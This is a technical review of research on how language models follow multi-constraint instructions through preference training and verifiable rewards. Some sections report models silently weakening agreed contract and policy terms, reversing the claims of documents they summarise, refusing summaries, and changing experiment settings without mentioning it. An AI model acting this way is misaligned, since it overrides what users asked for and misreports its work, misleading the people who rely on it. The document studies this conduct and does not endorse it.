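The test would use new instructions with unseen constraints, including semantic ones. If the copy trained on overall compliance beat the one trained on overall preference, the problem would be what labellers reward. If the copy trained on separate labels for each constraint did better still, combining the constraints into one judgement would also be losing useful information. On instructions where the starting model failed all 64 times, perhaps none of the copies would improve. If a word counter or more time to reason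 then raised the success rate, the failures would be due to a lack of ability.

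## Learned habits that override a stated requirement

A model can break a constraint that it has registered and is able to meet, because training has made some other behaviour more likely. For example, a model told not to apologise in a recall notice might do so anyway, because recall notices usually contain apologies or because labellers preferred warm answers. The user cannot tell from the apology alone whether this happened or the model lost track of the instruction.

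### Telling the causes apart

A model can miss a requirement through inability (it cannot meet the requirement), oversight (it could, but its answer ignores the requirement) or override (it registers the requirement but follows a habit or its own judgement instead). There is a rough test for each.

| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | Ask for the requirement alone, several times | The model keeps failing |
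| Oversight | Ask the model to check its answer against the instruction | It finds the fault and corrects it |
| Override | Keep the task and reverse the requirement | It complies in one direction but not in the other |

If a model apologises whenever someone asks it to but often ignores "do not apologise", a learned habit is the likely cause. This inference holds only if the two instructions are about equally hard to follow. For example, "at least 120 words" is easier for almost any model to follow than "exactly 120 words", whatever its habits.

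Researchers have used versions of the first two tests. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) separately measures whether small models can do a familiar task and whether they follow an instruction that conflicts with the task's usual objective. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026), a user asks for a French version of an answer that higher-priority instructions require to be in English. The researchers record whether the model stays in English, and also ask it whether the request conflicts with those instructions and whether its own answer broke them. A model that identifies the conflict when asked, but still answers in French, can interpret the rule. It may still have missed the rule when it first answered, because the researchers' question draws attention to it.

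### How a taste for length enters the labels

The best-documented habit is writing long answers. People and LLM judges both tend to prefer longer answers, and most requests don't specify a length, so labellers judge length by their own taste. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (Yuan et al., 2024) examined 3,200 preference pairs from OpenAssistant. The chosen answer was longer in 1,894 pairs and shorter in 1,083, and in the other 223 the lengths differed by fewer than ten words. Excluding those 223 pairs, the longer answer was chosen 64% of the time.

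Many of those longer answers were probably better, but a reward model can still learn to score length itself, and reinforcement learning then makes the tuned model's answers longer. DPO can produce the same bias without a separate reward model. Its implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so a longer answer has more tokens that can widen the margin between the preferred and rejected answers. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes one correction, SamPO, which samples tokens so that the two answers contribute more evenly.

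Yuan and colleagues concluded that public preference datasets contain few prompts that set length limits. If such prompts were common, the model could learn when to keep its answers short, and its habit of writing long ones would not matter much for constraints.

One test of this effect used 802 AlpacaEval prompts with an added word limit. Each limit was the length of the shortest answer that GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus or Mistral Large had given to the original prompt.

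| Model | Answers over the limit (%) | Average length (words) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 49.3 | 187 |
| GPT-4o | 39.0 | 180 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 37.0 | 183 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 28.2 | 162 |
| Mistral Large | 17.6 | 158 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 7.0 | 145 |
| Llama 2 70B, untuned | 62.6 | 582 |
| Llama 3 8B, untuned | 71.6 | 1,935 |

If the three models used to set the length limits had given their usual answers regardless of the limits, about two thirds of those answers would have been too long. About a third actually were, so the instruction prevented only about half the violations. The version of GPT-4 Turbo that helped set the limits exceeded them 46.1% of the time.

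A model with 8 billion parameters kept to the length limit far more often than GPT-4 Turbo, so a lack of ability does not explain the ranking well. Part of the 8-billion-parameter model's advantage may be that it writes shorter answers. The untuned models did worst, so post-training as a whole made models better at respecting limits, even if the preference data favoured longer answers.

### Training on explicit limits

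Yuan and colleagues then built preference pairs that put length and compliance in conflict. Suppose the chosen answer has 200 words and the rejected one 120. Their method makes two new pairs from these answers:

- With a limit of 210 words, both answers comply and the 200-word answer still wins.
- With a limit somewhere between 120 and 200 words, only the shorter answer complies, so the labels switch and it wins.

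The same two answers now appear with opposite labels, and only the limit has changed. A model cannot fit both pairs by liking long answers or by liking short ones. When the original winner was already the shorter answer, it wins both new pairs. The labels should therefore switch once for each of the 1,894 pairs with a longer winner. (The paper gives the number as 1,083, which is the count of pairs with a shorter winner.)

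The team trained Llama 2 and Llama 3 models with DPO on the original and new pairs together. The models exceeded the limits less often and won more comparisons in which an answer over the limit automatically lost. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports substantially lower violation rates and no loss on standard tasks.

The experiment used the ordinary DPO loss, and a few thousand pairs seem unlikely to have taught a model to count, so the improvement suggests that much of the original failure came from what the labels rewarded. But the shorter answer wins 68% of the new pairs, so a model could also cut violations by writing much less whenever a prompt mentions a limit. The experiment also covers only maximum lengths and provides little evidence about meeting a limit alongside four other constraints.

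Other methods add a length penalty to the DPO loss. This shortens answers in general, which helps a user who wants 100 words but may hurt one who wants 600. Preference pairs whose prompts state a length limit instead train the model to match the length requested.

GPT-5 passes nearly all of IFEval's prompts, some of which set word limits, so simple word limits are probably a much smaller problem for leading models than they were for the older GPT-4 Turbo.

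### Formatting and hedging

The evidence on formatting is thinner. The agents in *MultiVerse* often broke formatting instructions. The pattern was similar when the researchers removed most of the software that normally surrounds the agents, so the instructions in that software don't explain it. Models also differed in the types of instruction they broke. GPT-6 Astra broke only 1.1% of the instructions about when to ask for clarification, the lowest rate of any model. For some tasks, however, annotators kept adding instructions until a reference model failed, which probably favours instructions that go against models' defaults. *MultiVerse* also doesn't show whether those defaults come from preference data.

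OpenAI attributed InstructGPT's hedging partly to its own instructions, which told labellers to reward it. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) tracked hedging during the training of later models and found that DPO mostly increased something less visible than hedging.

In one experiment, models summarised documents that reported a claim as the finding of a large study. Each of the 940 documents had two versions, which differed only in whether the claim agreed with or contradicted what models generally accept. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, with or without a separate disclaimer. When asked directly for a summary, every model was close to perfect on the versions that agreed, so an inability to summarise could not explain failures on the versions that contradicted.

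The gap between the two versions was small after SFT and grew sharply with DPO. It went from 4.2 to 31.2 percentage points for Tülu 3 70B, from 6.3 to 26.1 for Tülu 3 8B, and from 5.0 to 11.3 for OLMo 3 7B. On safety-related topics, Tülu 3 70B's rate of faithful summaries fell from 90.9% to 36.3%. Hedging rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%, while summaries that reported the opposite of the source without noting the change rose from 6.2% to 46.9%.

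Zahraei and colleagues suggest that the preference pairs had marked faithful summaries of harmful claims as rejected. That can't be the whole cause, because in their own training run without safety data, SFT still produced a gap of 8.7 points and DPO added another 11.5. The requirement was also implicit in the task, and a user who asks for a summary of a false health claim may want a warning. Still, a prompt designed to reduce the problem did not resolve it, and the results are unusually direct evidence that preference training can strengthen an override.

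Newer models still show the gap, but their responses differ. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, at 32.3 points. On safety topics it refused 46.6% of the time, which counted as a failure, but reversed the claim in only 1.3% of summaries. Gemma 3 27B added a separate disclaimer to 24.4% of its summaries.

### When earlier answers set the pattern

A habit can also form within a single conversation. In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) told a model how to answer every question, such as by replying "USA" or by translating the question into Russian. They then inserted between one and 50 earlier replies, written as if they were the model's own, that broke the instruction, such as by replying "EU" or translating into French. They then asked a new question and recorded whether the model followed the instruction or the pattern in the inserted replies.

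The table shows how often some of the 13 models followed the instruction, averaged over all conversation lengths, in per cent.

| Model | Fixed phrase | Full task, such as translation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 67 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 11 | 22 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 10 | 57 |
| Hermes-4 70B | 2 | 4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1 | 32 |

"Always reply USA" is an easy instruction, and nearly all the models followed it after one contrary reply. After three, only six of the 13 still followed fixed-phrase instructions more than half the time. General ability did not predict which models kept following the instructions, and Camassa and Shiller have no firm explanation for Llama's results. Models resisted the pattern better when the instructions called for varied, free-form answers rather than a single repeated phrase, even when the content had nothing to do with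 the question.

This lends some support to the idea that accuracy fell over SEQUOR's long conversations partly because models were copying their own earlier mistakes.

Compliance also depended on the content of the instruction. Claude Opus 4.6 followed fixed-phrase instructions 87% of the time when the phrase agreed with its training, as with "I love being helpful" or "The earth is round", but 6% of the time when the required phrase was the opposite. The inserted replies contained the opposite of the required phrase, so in the second case both the pattern in those replies and the model's training worked against the instruction. Llama 3.3 70B followed both kinds of instruction at almost the same rate.

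In this comparison, reasoning raised GPT-5.2's rate on fixed phrases from 17% to 64%, and on full tasks from 57% to 92%. Hermes-4 went from 2% to 68% on fixed phrases, though it sometimes reached the right answer in its reasoning and then gave the wrong one, which is hard to attribute to oversight or inability. In the summarising test, however, asking Llama 3.1 70B to reason first widened the gap from 26.1 to 40.7 points. Reasoning can remind a model of an instruction, but it can also produce reasons not to follow it.

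Preference training also had opposite effects in the two studies. When Camassa and Shiller compared OLMo 3.1 32B after each stage of training, DPO increased resistance to the pattern the most. The results are compatible if preference training strengthens whatever the chosen answers have in common. That usually includes doing what the user asked, and may sometimes include correcting a claim the user only wanted summarised.

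The same study gives reason for caution about asking models to explain themselves. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would follow the instruction 14% of the time but did so 93% of the time. Asking for a prediction also changed later compliance, raising GPT-5.2's by 23 points and lowering Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 27.

### Silent changes to workplace documents

*I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) tested 15 models for overrides on 145 lawful, clear requests from ordinary business work, such as drafting payment terms the parties had already negotiated, writing an HR policy or updating an internal API. A model could write what the user asked for or set out suggested changes separately. An answer counted as a silent override if it weakened or altered the instruction without telling the user.

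Claude Opus 5.5 overrode the request on 42.8% of the prompts and Claude Fable 5.2 on 29.7%. Leaving out prompts without a complete result raises the figures to 46.3% and 35.8%. The other 13 models averaged 5.8%, or about 4.5% without Gemini 4 Neon (13.8%) and GPT-6.2 Sol (12.4%). In legal work, the two Claude models overrode 70.8% of requests and the others 19.9%. In one group of HR tasks, the figures were 66.7% and 5.1%.

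Most other models wrote most of the documents as asked, so inability is unlikely to explain the overrides. The exact rates are less certain, because lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether a change weakens a clause or just drafts it better. The study compared finished models, which differ in far more than their preference training, so its results cannot show which training stage caused the overrides.

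AlShikh also challenged Claude about 65 of the overrides over four turns, and in 75.4% of cases Claude admitted substituting its own judgement. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because, as Breunig (2026) points out in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, models almost always apologise when a user is annoyed, even if they made a good choice. Reversing the request would be a better test. If Claude softened a late-payment penalty but left an equally unusual term in the customer's favour unchanged, that would suggest a consistent preference.

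Users have made similar complaints about machine learning work. Pearl (2026), in *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’*, quotes the developer Pietro Schirano as saying that Claude models "try to sabotage the work at every stage". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company does not degrade answers about machine learning when serving the model, but had limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills during training. A model limited in this way would be less able to do the work, so it would do badly even when asked for nothing else. Breunig notes that the public complaints rest on screenshots and anecdotes, which can't distinguish this inability from override.

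### Departures that serve the user

Breunig argues in the models' defence that long tasks involve many choices the user never specified, and that users complain when a model stops to ask about each one. Users call a model proactive when they like its choices, but the same behaviour looks like incompetence or sabotage when they don't. In his own experiments, an offhand remark could lead Claude to change many variables on the next run without mentioning it. He had similar trouble with GPT and GLM models. Written instructions to change one thing at a time largely fixed the problem, which suggests the models were filling in an unstated requirement rather than overriding a stated one.

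That defence doesn't cover payment terms that two companies have already agreed. A warning that a clause is unwise may be correct and welcome, but someone who receives a contract with an unflagged, softened clause may sign it without noticing the change. A summary also doesn't need to reverse its source to protect readers from a false health claim, because a separate disclaimer is enough.

*ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that models can often detect constraints that contradict each other, but when answering such instructions they rarely tell the user about the conflict or ask which constraint to keep. In the detection test, DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.5% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 87.3% on a measure that penalises both missed conflicts and false alarms.

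Flagging a departure from the instructions can itself break a strict format. A note added after the phone number would break the rule that the recall notice must end with it, and software that publishes the notice automatically would publish the note too. Developers who want models to report departures need to provide another place for those reports, such as a separate field that a person reads before the notice goes out.

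## Preference pairs built around individual constraints

The label on an ordinary preference pair doesn't show which difference between the two answers mattered. Developers can still use preference training but build pairs whose two sides differ in a known constraint. Yuan and colleagues built such pairs for word limits, and several other methods build them for constraints in general.

He, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *From Complex to Simple*, correct a failed answer and prefer the corrected version. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *IOPO*, write two similar instructions with an answer to each, and train the model to match them up. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MuSC*, get the rejected answer by leaving constraints out of the instruction. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025), or RPO, rewrites the constraints that the chosen answer broke. For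 the recall notice, they might build these pairs:

| Method | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| From Complex to Simple | A notice after a stronger model has removed its apology and cut it from 131 words to 115 | The same notice before correction |
| IOPO | A notice without an apology for "do not apologise", and one with an apology for "apologise" | The same two notices, each with the other instruction |
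| MuSC | A notice written from the full instruction | A notice written from a copy without the word limit and the phone number |
| RPO | A 131-word notice with an apology, for an instruction changed to require both | Another notice, for the same changed instruction |

### Correcting a failed answer

He et al. took 1,467 instructions and added constraints of the types used in IFEval, usually three to five per instruction. Llama-2-13B-Chat answered them, IFEval's programs identified the failed constraints, and GPT-3.5-turbo fixed these one at a time, so an answer with two faults produced three versions. DPO then trained the model to prefer the final version to each earlier one, and an SFT term trained it to reproduce that version.

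Correcting Llama's answers worked better than asking GPT-3.5-turbo, the stronger model, for new ones. Llama's original answers met every constraint 6.4% of the time, GPT-3.5-turbo's answers 21.5%, and the corrected answers 35.0%. Nearly two thirds of the corrected answers still missed at least one constraint, possibly because fixing one violation can cause another. For example, adding a phone number can push a notice over its word limit.

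### Comparing instructions as well as answers

Zhang and colleagues built a much larger dataset, TRACE, with 119,345 training instructions that average 4.4 constraints each. Qwen2-72B-Instruct added the constraints, wrote the answers and rated them. To make a pair of instructions, it started with an instruction x₁ and a good answer y₁, and changed the constraints so that y₁ no longer complied. It then wrote a new answer, y₂, for the changed instruction, x₂.

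It added, revised or deleted some of the constraints. Deleting is an odd choice, because a response that meets five constraints also meets any four of them. Qwen checked the finished pairs, which may have removed some of these cases.

With r̂ for DPO's implicit reward, IOPO's loss simplifies to:

loss = −log σ([r̂(x₁, y₁) − r̂(x₁, y₂)] + [r̂(x₂, y₂) − r̂(x₂, y₁)])

Each bracket is the margin DPO would use for one of the two instructions. Grouping the same four terms by answer instead compares how well each answer fits the two instructions. Instructional ORPO makes this second comparison for a single text.

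DPO could train on the same two pairs, but with a separate loss for each. Suppose the first margin is 2 and the second is −1, so the model ranks the responses to the second instruction in the wrong order. DPO would give the pairs weights of 0.12 and 0.73, which concentrates training on the mistake. IOPO adds the margins and gives both pairs a weight of 0.27.

The next table shows the percentage of answers that met every constraint. The TRACE columns cover its test instructions with several constraints, and GPT-4o judged the answers. For ordinary DPO, Qwen2-72B-Instruct wrote rejected answers that were meant to follow the constraints less well. For the row below it, Zhang and colleagues trained on IOPO's pairs with the DPO loss.

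| Training | Qwen2-7B: TRACE | Qwen2-7B: IFEval | Llama 3.1 8B: TRACE | Llama 3.1 8B: IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original chat model | 54.5 | 51.6 | 52.9 | 74.3 |
| SFT | 56.1 | 52.3 | 62.9 | 71.0 |
| PPO | 57.7 | 51.4 | 57.3 | 69.9 |
| ORPO | 61.7 | 53.1 | 63.1 | 72.3 |
| DPO | 67.2 | 52.7 | 69.2 | 71.5 |
| DPO on IOPO's pairs | 67.1 | 56.7 | 69.0 | 77.9 |
| IOPO | 68.9 | 59.9 | 70.7 | 78.2 |

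IOPO beat ordinary DPO on IFEval by 7.2 points with Qwen and 6.7 with Llama. Most of that gain came from the new pairs, which added 4.0 and 6.4 points even with the DPO loss. On TRACE, the new pairs made no difference and the new loss added less than two points. Ordinary DPO had lowered Llama's IFEval score, so IOPO's gain over the original Llama model was only 3.9 points. IOPO took 30% longer to train than DPO and used about twice the memory.

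The table is also one of the few direct comparisons of PPO, DPO and ORPO on complex instructions. DPO led ORPO by about six points on TRACE and trailed it by less than one point on IFEval, while PPO came last on both. PPO and ORPO are sensitive to their settings, so more tuning might change their ranking.

### Leaving constraints out

MuSC builds its preference pairs without a stronger model. The model being trained splits an instruction into its constraints, drops some at random and writes two answers, one to the full instruction and one to the shortened version. DPO then treats both as answers to the full instruction, with the first as chosen and the second as rejected.

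These steps don't guarantee that the chosen answer meets every constraint. In the paper's example, a poem has to describe a night scene without mentioning the moon or stars, but the chosen poem begins with "Moonlight". The rejected answer may also meet a missing constraint by chance.

Huang and colleagues also change the DPO loss so that some tokens count more than others:

loss = −log σ(β Σ wₜ log(π_θ / π_ref) − β Σ wₜ log(π_θ / π_ref))

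The first sum runs over the tokens of the chosen answer and the second over those of the rejected one. The weight wₜ depends on entropy, which measures how unsure the model is about the next token. For a token in the chosen answer, the weight is the entropy under the full instruction divided by the entropy under the shortened one. For a token in the rejected answer, the ratio is inverted. All weights are capped at 2.

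Suppose the model is fairly sure that a phone number comes next when given the full instruction (entropy 0.5), but unsure when given the shortened one (entropy 1.5). The ratio of the two entropies is 3, so if the rejected notice continues with something else, that token gets the maximum weight of 2. A token at such a point in the chosen notice gets a weight of only 0.33. Entropy is an indirect guide to whether a token breaks a constraint, because it only measures the model's confidence.

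With 2,000 existing instructions, MuSC raised the all-constraints rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct on CFBench, a test judged by GPT-4o, from 24% to 30%. DPO on the same pairs without token weights also reached 30%, while DPO on pairs the model had sampled and ranked itself reached 27%. In a second run, with instructions the model had generated, adding token weights raised the rate from 28% to 32%. As with IOPO, much of the improvement came from the pairs.

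### Reversing the constraints an answer broke

RPO addresses the problem that neither answer in a pair may be good enough. Of the two recall notices discussed earlier, the fluent one ran to 131 words and apologised, while the dull one left out the closing phone number. RPO would keep the fluent notice as the chosen answer and change the instruction to ask for at least 120 words and an apology. The fluent notice would then meet all five constraints and the dull one would miss three, so the preference label would be correct for every constraint on which they differ.

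RPO uses answers that a strict filter would discard. The paper's tables imply that RPO trained on about 20,000 pairs and DPO on about 5,000. With models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, RPO did better than DPO on SysBench and Multi-IF, which test instruction following in multi-turn conversations. RPO's loss also requires the chosen answer to score higher than the rejected one by a margin, so the main results reflect the combined effect of a different loss, more data and cleaner labels.

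Some constraints have no obvious opposite. The reverse of "write in a friendly tone" could be a hostile or neutral tone, and a chosen answer that failed to be friendly may fit only one of these. In a manual check of 500 reversals, 85.2% were perfect, 8.4% were unacceptable and 2.4% were impossible. If errors are independent, an instruction with two reversed constraints has a 27% chance of at least one imperfect reversal.

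### What makes a pair useful

RPO is based on the assumption that a chosen answer should be flawless. Kim, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested this and several other assumptions in *A Systematic Examination of Preference Learning through the Lens of Instruction-Following*. They used DPO and the same starting model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, throughout and changed only the preference pairs.

They first wrote programs to check 23 types of constraint that are not in IFEval, such as a fixed number of parentheses or a closing summary marked "TL;DR". Then they used Llama 3.1 70B Instruct to build about 48,000 prompts:

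1. The model removed the constraints from existing prompts and used the results as examples for writing new ones.
2. A second, smaller model found prompts with nearly the same meaning, and the team removed the duplicates.
3. The team drew random sets of four, five or six constraints that did not contradict each other.
4. The large model filled in details that depended on the topic, such as a required opening sentence, and rewrote everything as a natural request.

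Compatible constraints can still make each other harder to satisfy. One prompt requires at least seven words of 12 or more letters but forbids words longer than 12 letters, so the story needs at least seven words of exactly 12 letters. Each sentence must also be longer than the one before, starting from a set 26-word opening.

Kim and colleagues had the 8-billion-parameter model write 64 answers to each prompt, scored them with the programs, and chose pairs by the number of constraints each answer met. The table shows results for training on prompts with four constraints, using the same amount of data in each row. The last two columns give the percentage of answers that met every constraint, on IFEval and on new prompts with four of IFEval's constraints. Before training, the model scored 71.7 on IFEval and 27.8 on the new prompts.

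| Chosen answer meets | Rejected answer meets | IFEval | Four constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 79.2 | 37.5 |
| 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 79.0 | 39.5 |
| 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 77.4 | 37.7 |
| 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 78.7 | 38.5 |
| 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 74.1 | 33.4 |
| 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 74.6 | 33.6 |

The gap between the two answers mattered much more than whether the chosen one was perfect. Training on prompts with five constraints gave the same pattern. This weakens the case for discarding every pair with an imperfect chosen answer, at least when that answer meets most of its constraints. It also suggests another explanation for RPO's results, since reversing constraints both widens the gap and makes the chosen answer perfect.

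In the weakest pairs, the two answers differed by only one constraint. They were sampled separately, though, so they also differed in wording, structure and other ways, and the result doesn't necessarily count against methods that try to isolate a constraint. Kim and colleagues built a second set of pairs with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds an answer in stages and tries several continuations at each stage. Two answers from the same branch share an opening and differ only after it.

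Shared openings helped most when the answers differed by one constraint, adding between 0.4 and 2.9 points on IFEval. When the answers differed by three, the effect ranged from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 0.3. A small difference in compliance therefore seems more useful for training when the answers differ less in other ways. Mixing pairs with large and small gaps sometimes beat using only large gaps.

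Harder training prompts did not produce better results on hard tests. With the gap between answers and the amount of data held fixed, models were tested on prompts with six constraints. Training on prompts with four constraints beat training on prompts with six in three of four comparisons, and the fourth was almost a tie. Earlier work by He and colleagues found a related pattern with SFT. Training a 7-billion-parameter model mostly on instructions with three to five constraints improved its results on instructions with one to three, but its success rate on instructions with four fell from 30.9% to 22.3%. Conifer, a 2024 instruction-tuning dataset, addresses difficulty by having the model learn progressively.

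DPO also did better than SFT on the chosen answers alone. On prompts with six constraints, the original model met all six 7.3% of the time, the SFT model 7.1% and the DPO model 13.6%. The types of constraint in these tests were absent from training, so some of what the model learned carried over. However, the training set's ban on full stops is close to IFEval's ban on commas.

### A direct comparison from 2026

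Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*, argue that IOPO and MuSC use too narrow a range of altered instructions, because they concentrate on cases where no answer could satisfy both the original and the altered version. They add cases where the valid answers overlap. Suppose "under 120 words" becomes "between 100 and 150 words". A 90-word notice satisfies only the first limit, a 135-word notice only the second, and a 110-word notice both. This gives four pairs:

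- For the original limit, the 90-word and 110-word notices each beat the 135-word one.
- For the new limit, the 135-word and 110-word notices each beat the 90-word one.

The method also uses stricter limits, such as under 100 words, and looser ones, such as under 150. DeepSeek V3.1 alters the instructions, writes the answers, and writes a separate program to check each constraint.

Li and colleagues compared their pairs with ordinary pairs of passing and failing answers, with those from *From Complex to Simple*, and with those from AutoIF, which uses a language model to write both instructions and checking programs. Each method used DPO with 12,000 training examples. The table shows the percentage of instructions for which answers met every constraint.

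| Pairs | Qwen2.5 7B: IFEval | IFBench | FollowBench | Llama 3.1 8B: IFEval | IFBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 71.2 | 26.5 | 50.9 | 80.6 | 22.5 | 51.5 |
| Passing and failing answers | 75.7 | 24.8 | 46.2 | 81.5 | 23.8 | 46.8 |
| From Complex to Simple | 74.1 | 27.6 | 51.6 | 76.9 | 33.7 | 50.8 |
| AutoIF | 74.1 | 31.3 | 52.5 | 84.3 | 35.7 | 49.3 |
| Li and colleagues, from IFEval prompts | 90.7 | 32.0 | 55.4 | 88.0 | 36.4 | 55.1 |
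| Li and colleagues, from IFBench's training prompts | 82.2 | 34.9 | 57.5 | 88.7 | 34.4 | 57.2 |

*From Complex to Simple* scored lower than ordinary pairs on IFEval with both models, but 2.8 and 9.9 points higher on IFBench. Its published pairs come from Llama 2 and GPT-3.5-turbo, so Llama 3.1 may have little to learn from them about IFEval's constraints. The comparison leaves out IOPO, MuSC and RPO, so it can't show which of the newer methods works best.

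The largest gain, on IFEval, is the least convincing because Li and colleagues split IFEval into 433 prompts for training and 108 for testing, so the model practised the same types of constraint in the same style of prompt. With Qwen, their IFEval-trained model beat AutoIF by 16.6 points on the IFEval test but by only 0.7 on IFBench. With only 108 test prompts, each IFEval score is also uncertain by several points. The FollowBench gains are better evidence of a general skill, because that test includes semantic constraints and the training pairs covered only format constraints.

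### Who writes the answers and who checks them

In the baseline that paired passing answers with failing ones, DeepSeek wrote the chosen answers and the model being trained wrote the rejected ones. A model could learn from these pairs to sound like DeepSeek without learning much about constraints. Li and colleagues used DeepSeek for both sides of their own pairs, which removes that shortcut and probably accounts for some of their lead.

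A stronger model's answers also help directly. The same method raised Qwen2.5 7B's IFEval score to 90.7 when DeepSeek wrote the answers used in training, but to 76.9 when Qwen wrote its own. Two other methods that trained on the model's own answers, UltraIF and SPaR, reached only 67.1 and 72.2. A leading laboratory has no stronger outside model to learn from, so the gain to 76.9 may be more relevant to its best models.

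Every method also depends on knowing which constraints an answer meets. Li and colleagues tested their checkers on 108 answers to IFEval prompts, 27 of which broke a constraint. Separate programs for each constraint caught all 27 but rejected 15 good answers. DeepSeek's programs had an advantage because the team had them rewritten if they failed more than one of six test cases. An LLM judge that assessed the whole answer passed four of the 27 bad answers and rejected 29 good ones. Passing a bad answer rewards a violation, while rejecting a good one wastes data, or teaches the model the wrong lesson if the answer is used as the rejected one in a pair. Training with the separate programs gave an IFEval score of 85.4, compared with 80.8 with the judge.

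These were all format constraints. IOPO's pairs also cover tone, audience and style. The same model wrote and rated the answers in the TRACE training set, and Zhang and colleagues had people check only the test set because of the cost. A pair meant to teach a semantic constraint may therefore repeat the model's mistake about whether an answer meets it.

Most of these experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the gains may be smaller for stronger models. MuSC raised the all-constraints rate on CFBench by 11 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, but by only 5 points for a 32-billion-parameter one. Li and colleagues tried their method on Qwen3 8B, which already scored 89.4 on IFEval. Its IFEval score changed by less than half a point, while its IFBench score rose by three to four points.

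## Rewards that check each requirement

Preference pairs usually stay fixed during training, so a model that has stopped apologising in recall notices may still be training on pairs about apologies. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model instead writes new answers throughout training, programs score them on which constraints they meet, and training makes higher-scoring answers more likely. The programs replace RLHF's reward model, so nobody has to judge which answer is better overall.

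### How GRPO turns checks into updates

Most of this work uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 to train models in mathematics. It works like PPO but has no value model, because it compares each answer with other answers to the same instruction instead. Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026), in *MDP-GRPO*, apply it to several constraints as follows:

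1. The model writes a group of answers to one instruction, typically four to 16.
2. Programs check every constraint, and each answer's reward r is the share of constraints it meets.
3. The training software turns each reward into an advantage by comparing it with the rest of the group.
4. PPO's clipped objective makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely, with a KL penalty for straying from the reference model.

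The advantage of answer i is:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation + a tiny constant)

Suppose a model writes four recall notices, and programs check each one against all five constraints, using a word search to find apologies. The table shows each notice's advantage under this partial-credit reward and under an all-or-nothing reward, which gives 1 to a notice that passes every check and 0 to any other.

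| Notice | Constraints met | Partial credit | Advantage | All-or-nothing | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: no faults | 5 | 1.0 | +1.15 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Second: 131 words | 4 | 0.8 | +0.23 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Third: no closing phone number | 4 | 0.8 | +0.23 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Fourth: 140 words, four paragraphs, no phone number | 2 | 0.4 | −1.61 | 0 | −0.58 |

The second and third notices break different rules but get the same advantage, because training uses only one number per answer even though the programs check each constraint separately. With partial credit, that number is positive for the second notice, so training makes its extra words slightly more likely along with the rest of the notice. This effect should average out over many groups, because notices over the word limit score lower than similar notices within it.

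If all four notices earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that instruction. Another problem is that dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the differences between rewards. If three notices are perfect, each gets an advantage of +0.58 and the fourth gets −1.73, whether the fourth misses one constraint or all five.

Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues sample the answers in a group at different levels of randomness, so that fewer groups have identical scores. They also add a second advantage, which compares the reward with a fixed standard:

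δᵢ = 2√C × (rᵢ − 0.5)

C is the number of constraints. Together with two smaller changes, this improved strict constraint satisfaction by up to 5.0% over ordinary GRPO on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. However, the fixed standard can reward the model for a fault that every answer shares. If all four notices exceed the word limit but meet every other constraint, each gets a δ of +1.34.

### Partial credit and all-or-nothing rewards

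All-or-nothing rewards make GRPO resemble preference training. *MulFeRL* (2026) shows that, before clipping and penalties, the update for a group with both passes and failures points in this direction:

average ∇log π(passing answers) − average ∇log π(failing answers)

DPO's gradient has the same form, with a chosen answer in place of the passing ones and a rejected answer in place of the failing ones. In GRPO, the current model writes the answers itself, and the checks determine which ones pass.

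Partial credit gives the model something to learn from when no answer is perfect, but it can also slow training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, proved that training can shift probability towards answers with middling rewards and stall progress for an arbitrarily long time. In the simplest case they analyse, how strongly training favours an answer is given by the answer's probability multiplied by its reward minus the average reward.

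Suppose 60% of a model's notices meet four of five constraints, 38% meet two and 2% meet all five, and each kind counts as a single answer. The average reward, measured as the share of constraints met, is 0.652. The pull towards the notices that meet four constraints is 0.6 × 0.148, or 0.089, and the pull towards the perfect ones is 0.02 × 0.348, or 0.007. Training would favour the near misses about 13 times as strongly. With an all-or-nothing reward, only the perfect notices would become more likely.

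But the calculation assumes that training takes every possible answer into account. In practice, if a model succeeds 2% of the time, 85% of groups of eight answers will contain no perfect notice, and the model will learn nothing from those groups under an all-or-nothing reward.

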